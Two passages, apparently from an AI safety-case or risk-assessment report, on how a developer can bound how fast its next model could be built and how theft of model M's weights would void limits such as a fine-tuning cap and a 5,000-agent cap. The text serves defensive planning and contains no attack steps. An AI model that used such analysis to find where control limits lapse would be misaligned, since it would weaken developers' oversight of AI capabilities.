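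The best evidence here comes from the developer's own records. The developer needs to know how long recent successors took to build, how quickly that time is falling, and which steps it cannot shorten. Even its fastest plausible schedule should take more than six months. The developer can also monitor milestones. If the final training run takes three months and the staff are ready to start it after one month, the developer will learn in that first month that it may finish too early.

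If someone stole M's weights, the company would need to rewrite the agent and fleet versions. It could no longer enforce the 1% limit on fine-tuning, the cap of 5,000 agents or the March deadline, so it would have to replace them with the resources of the most capable realistic thief. If that thief were a government with its own AI programme, it might be able to build a more capable model even without M. The company would then have to estimate how much sooner the government could do so with M's help.
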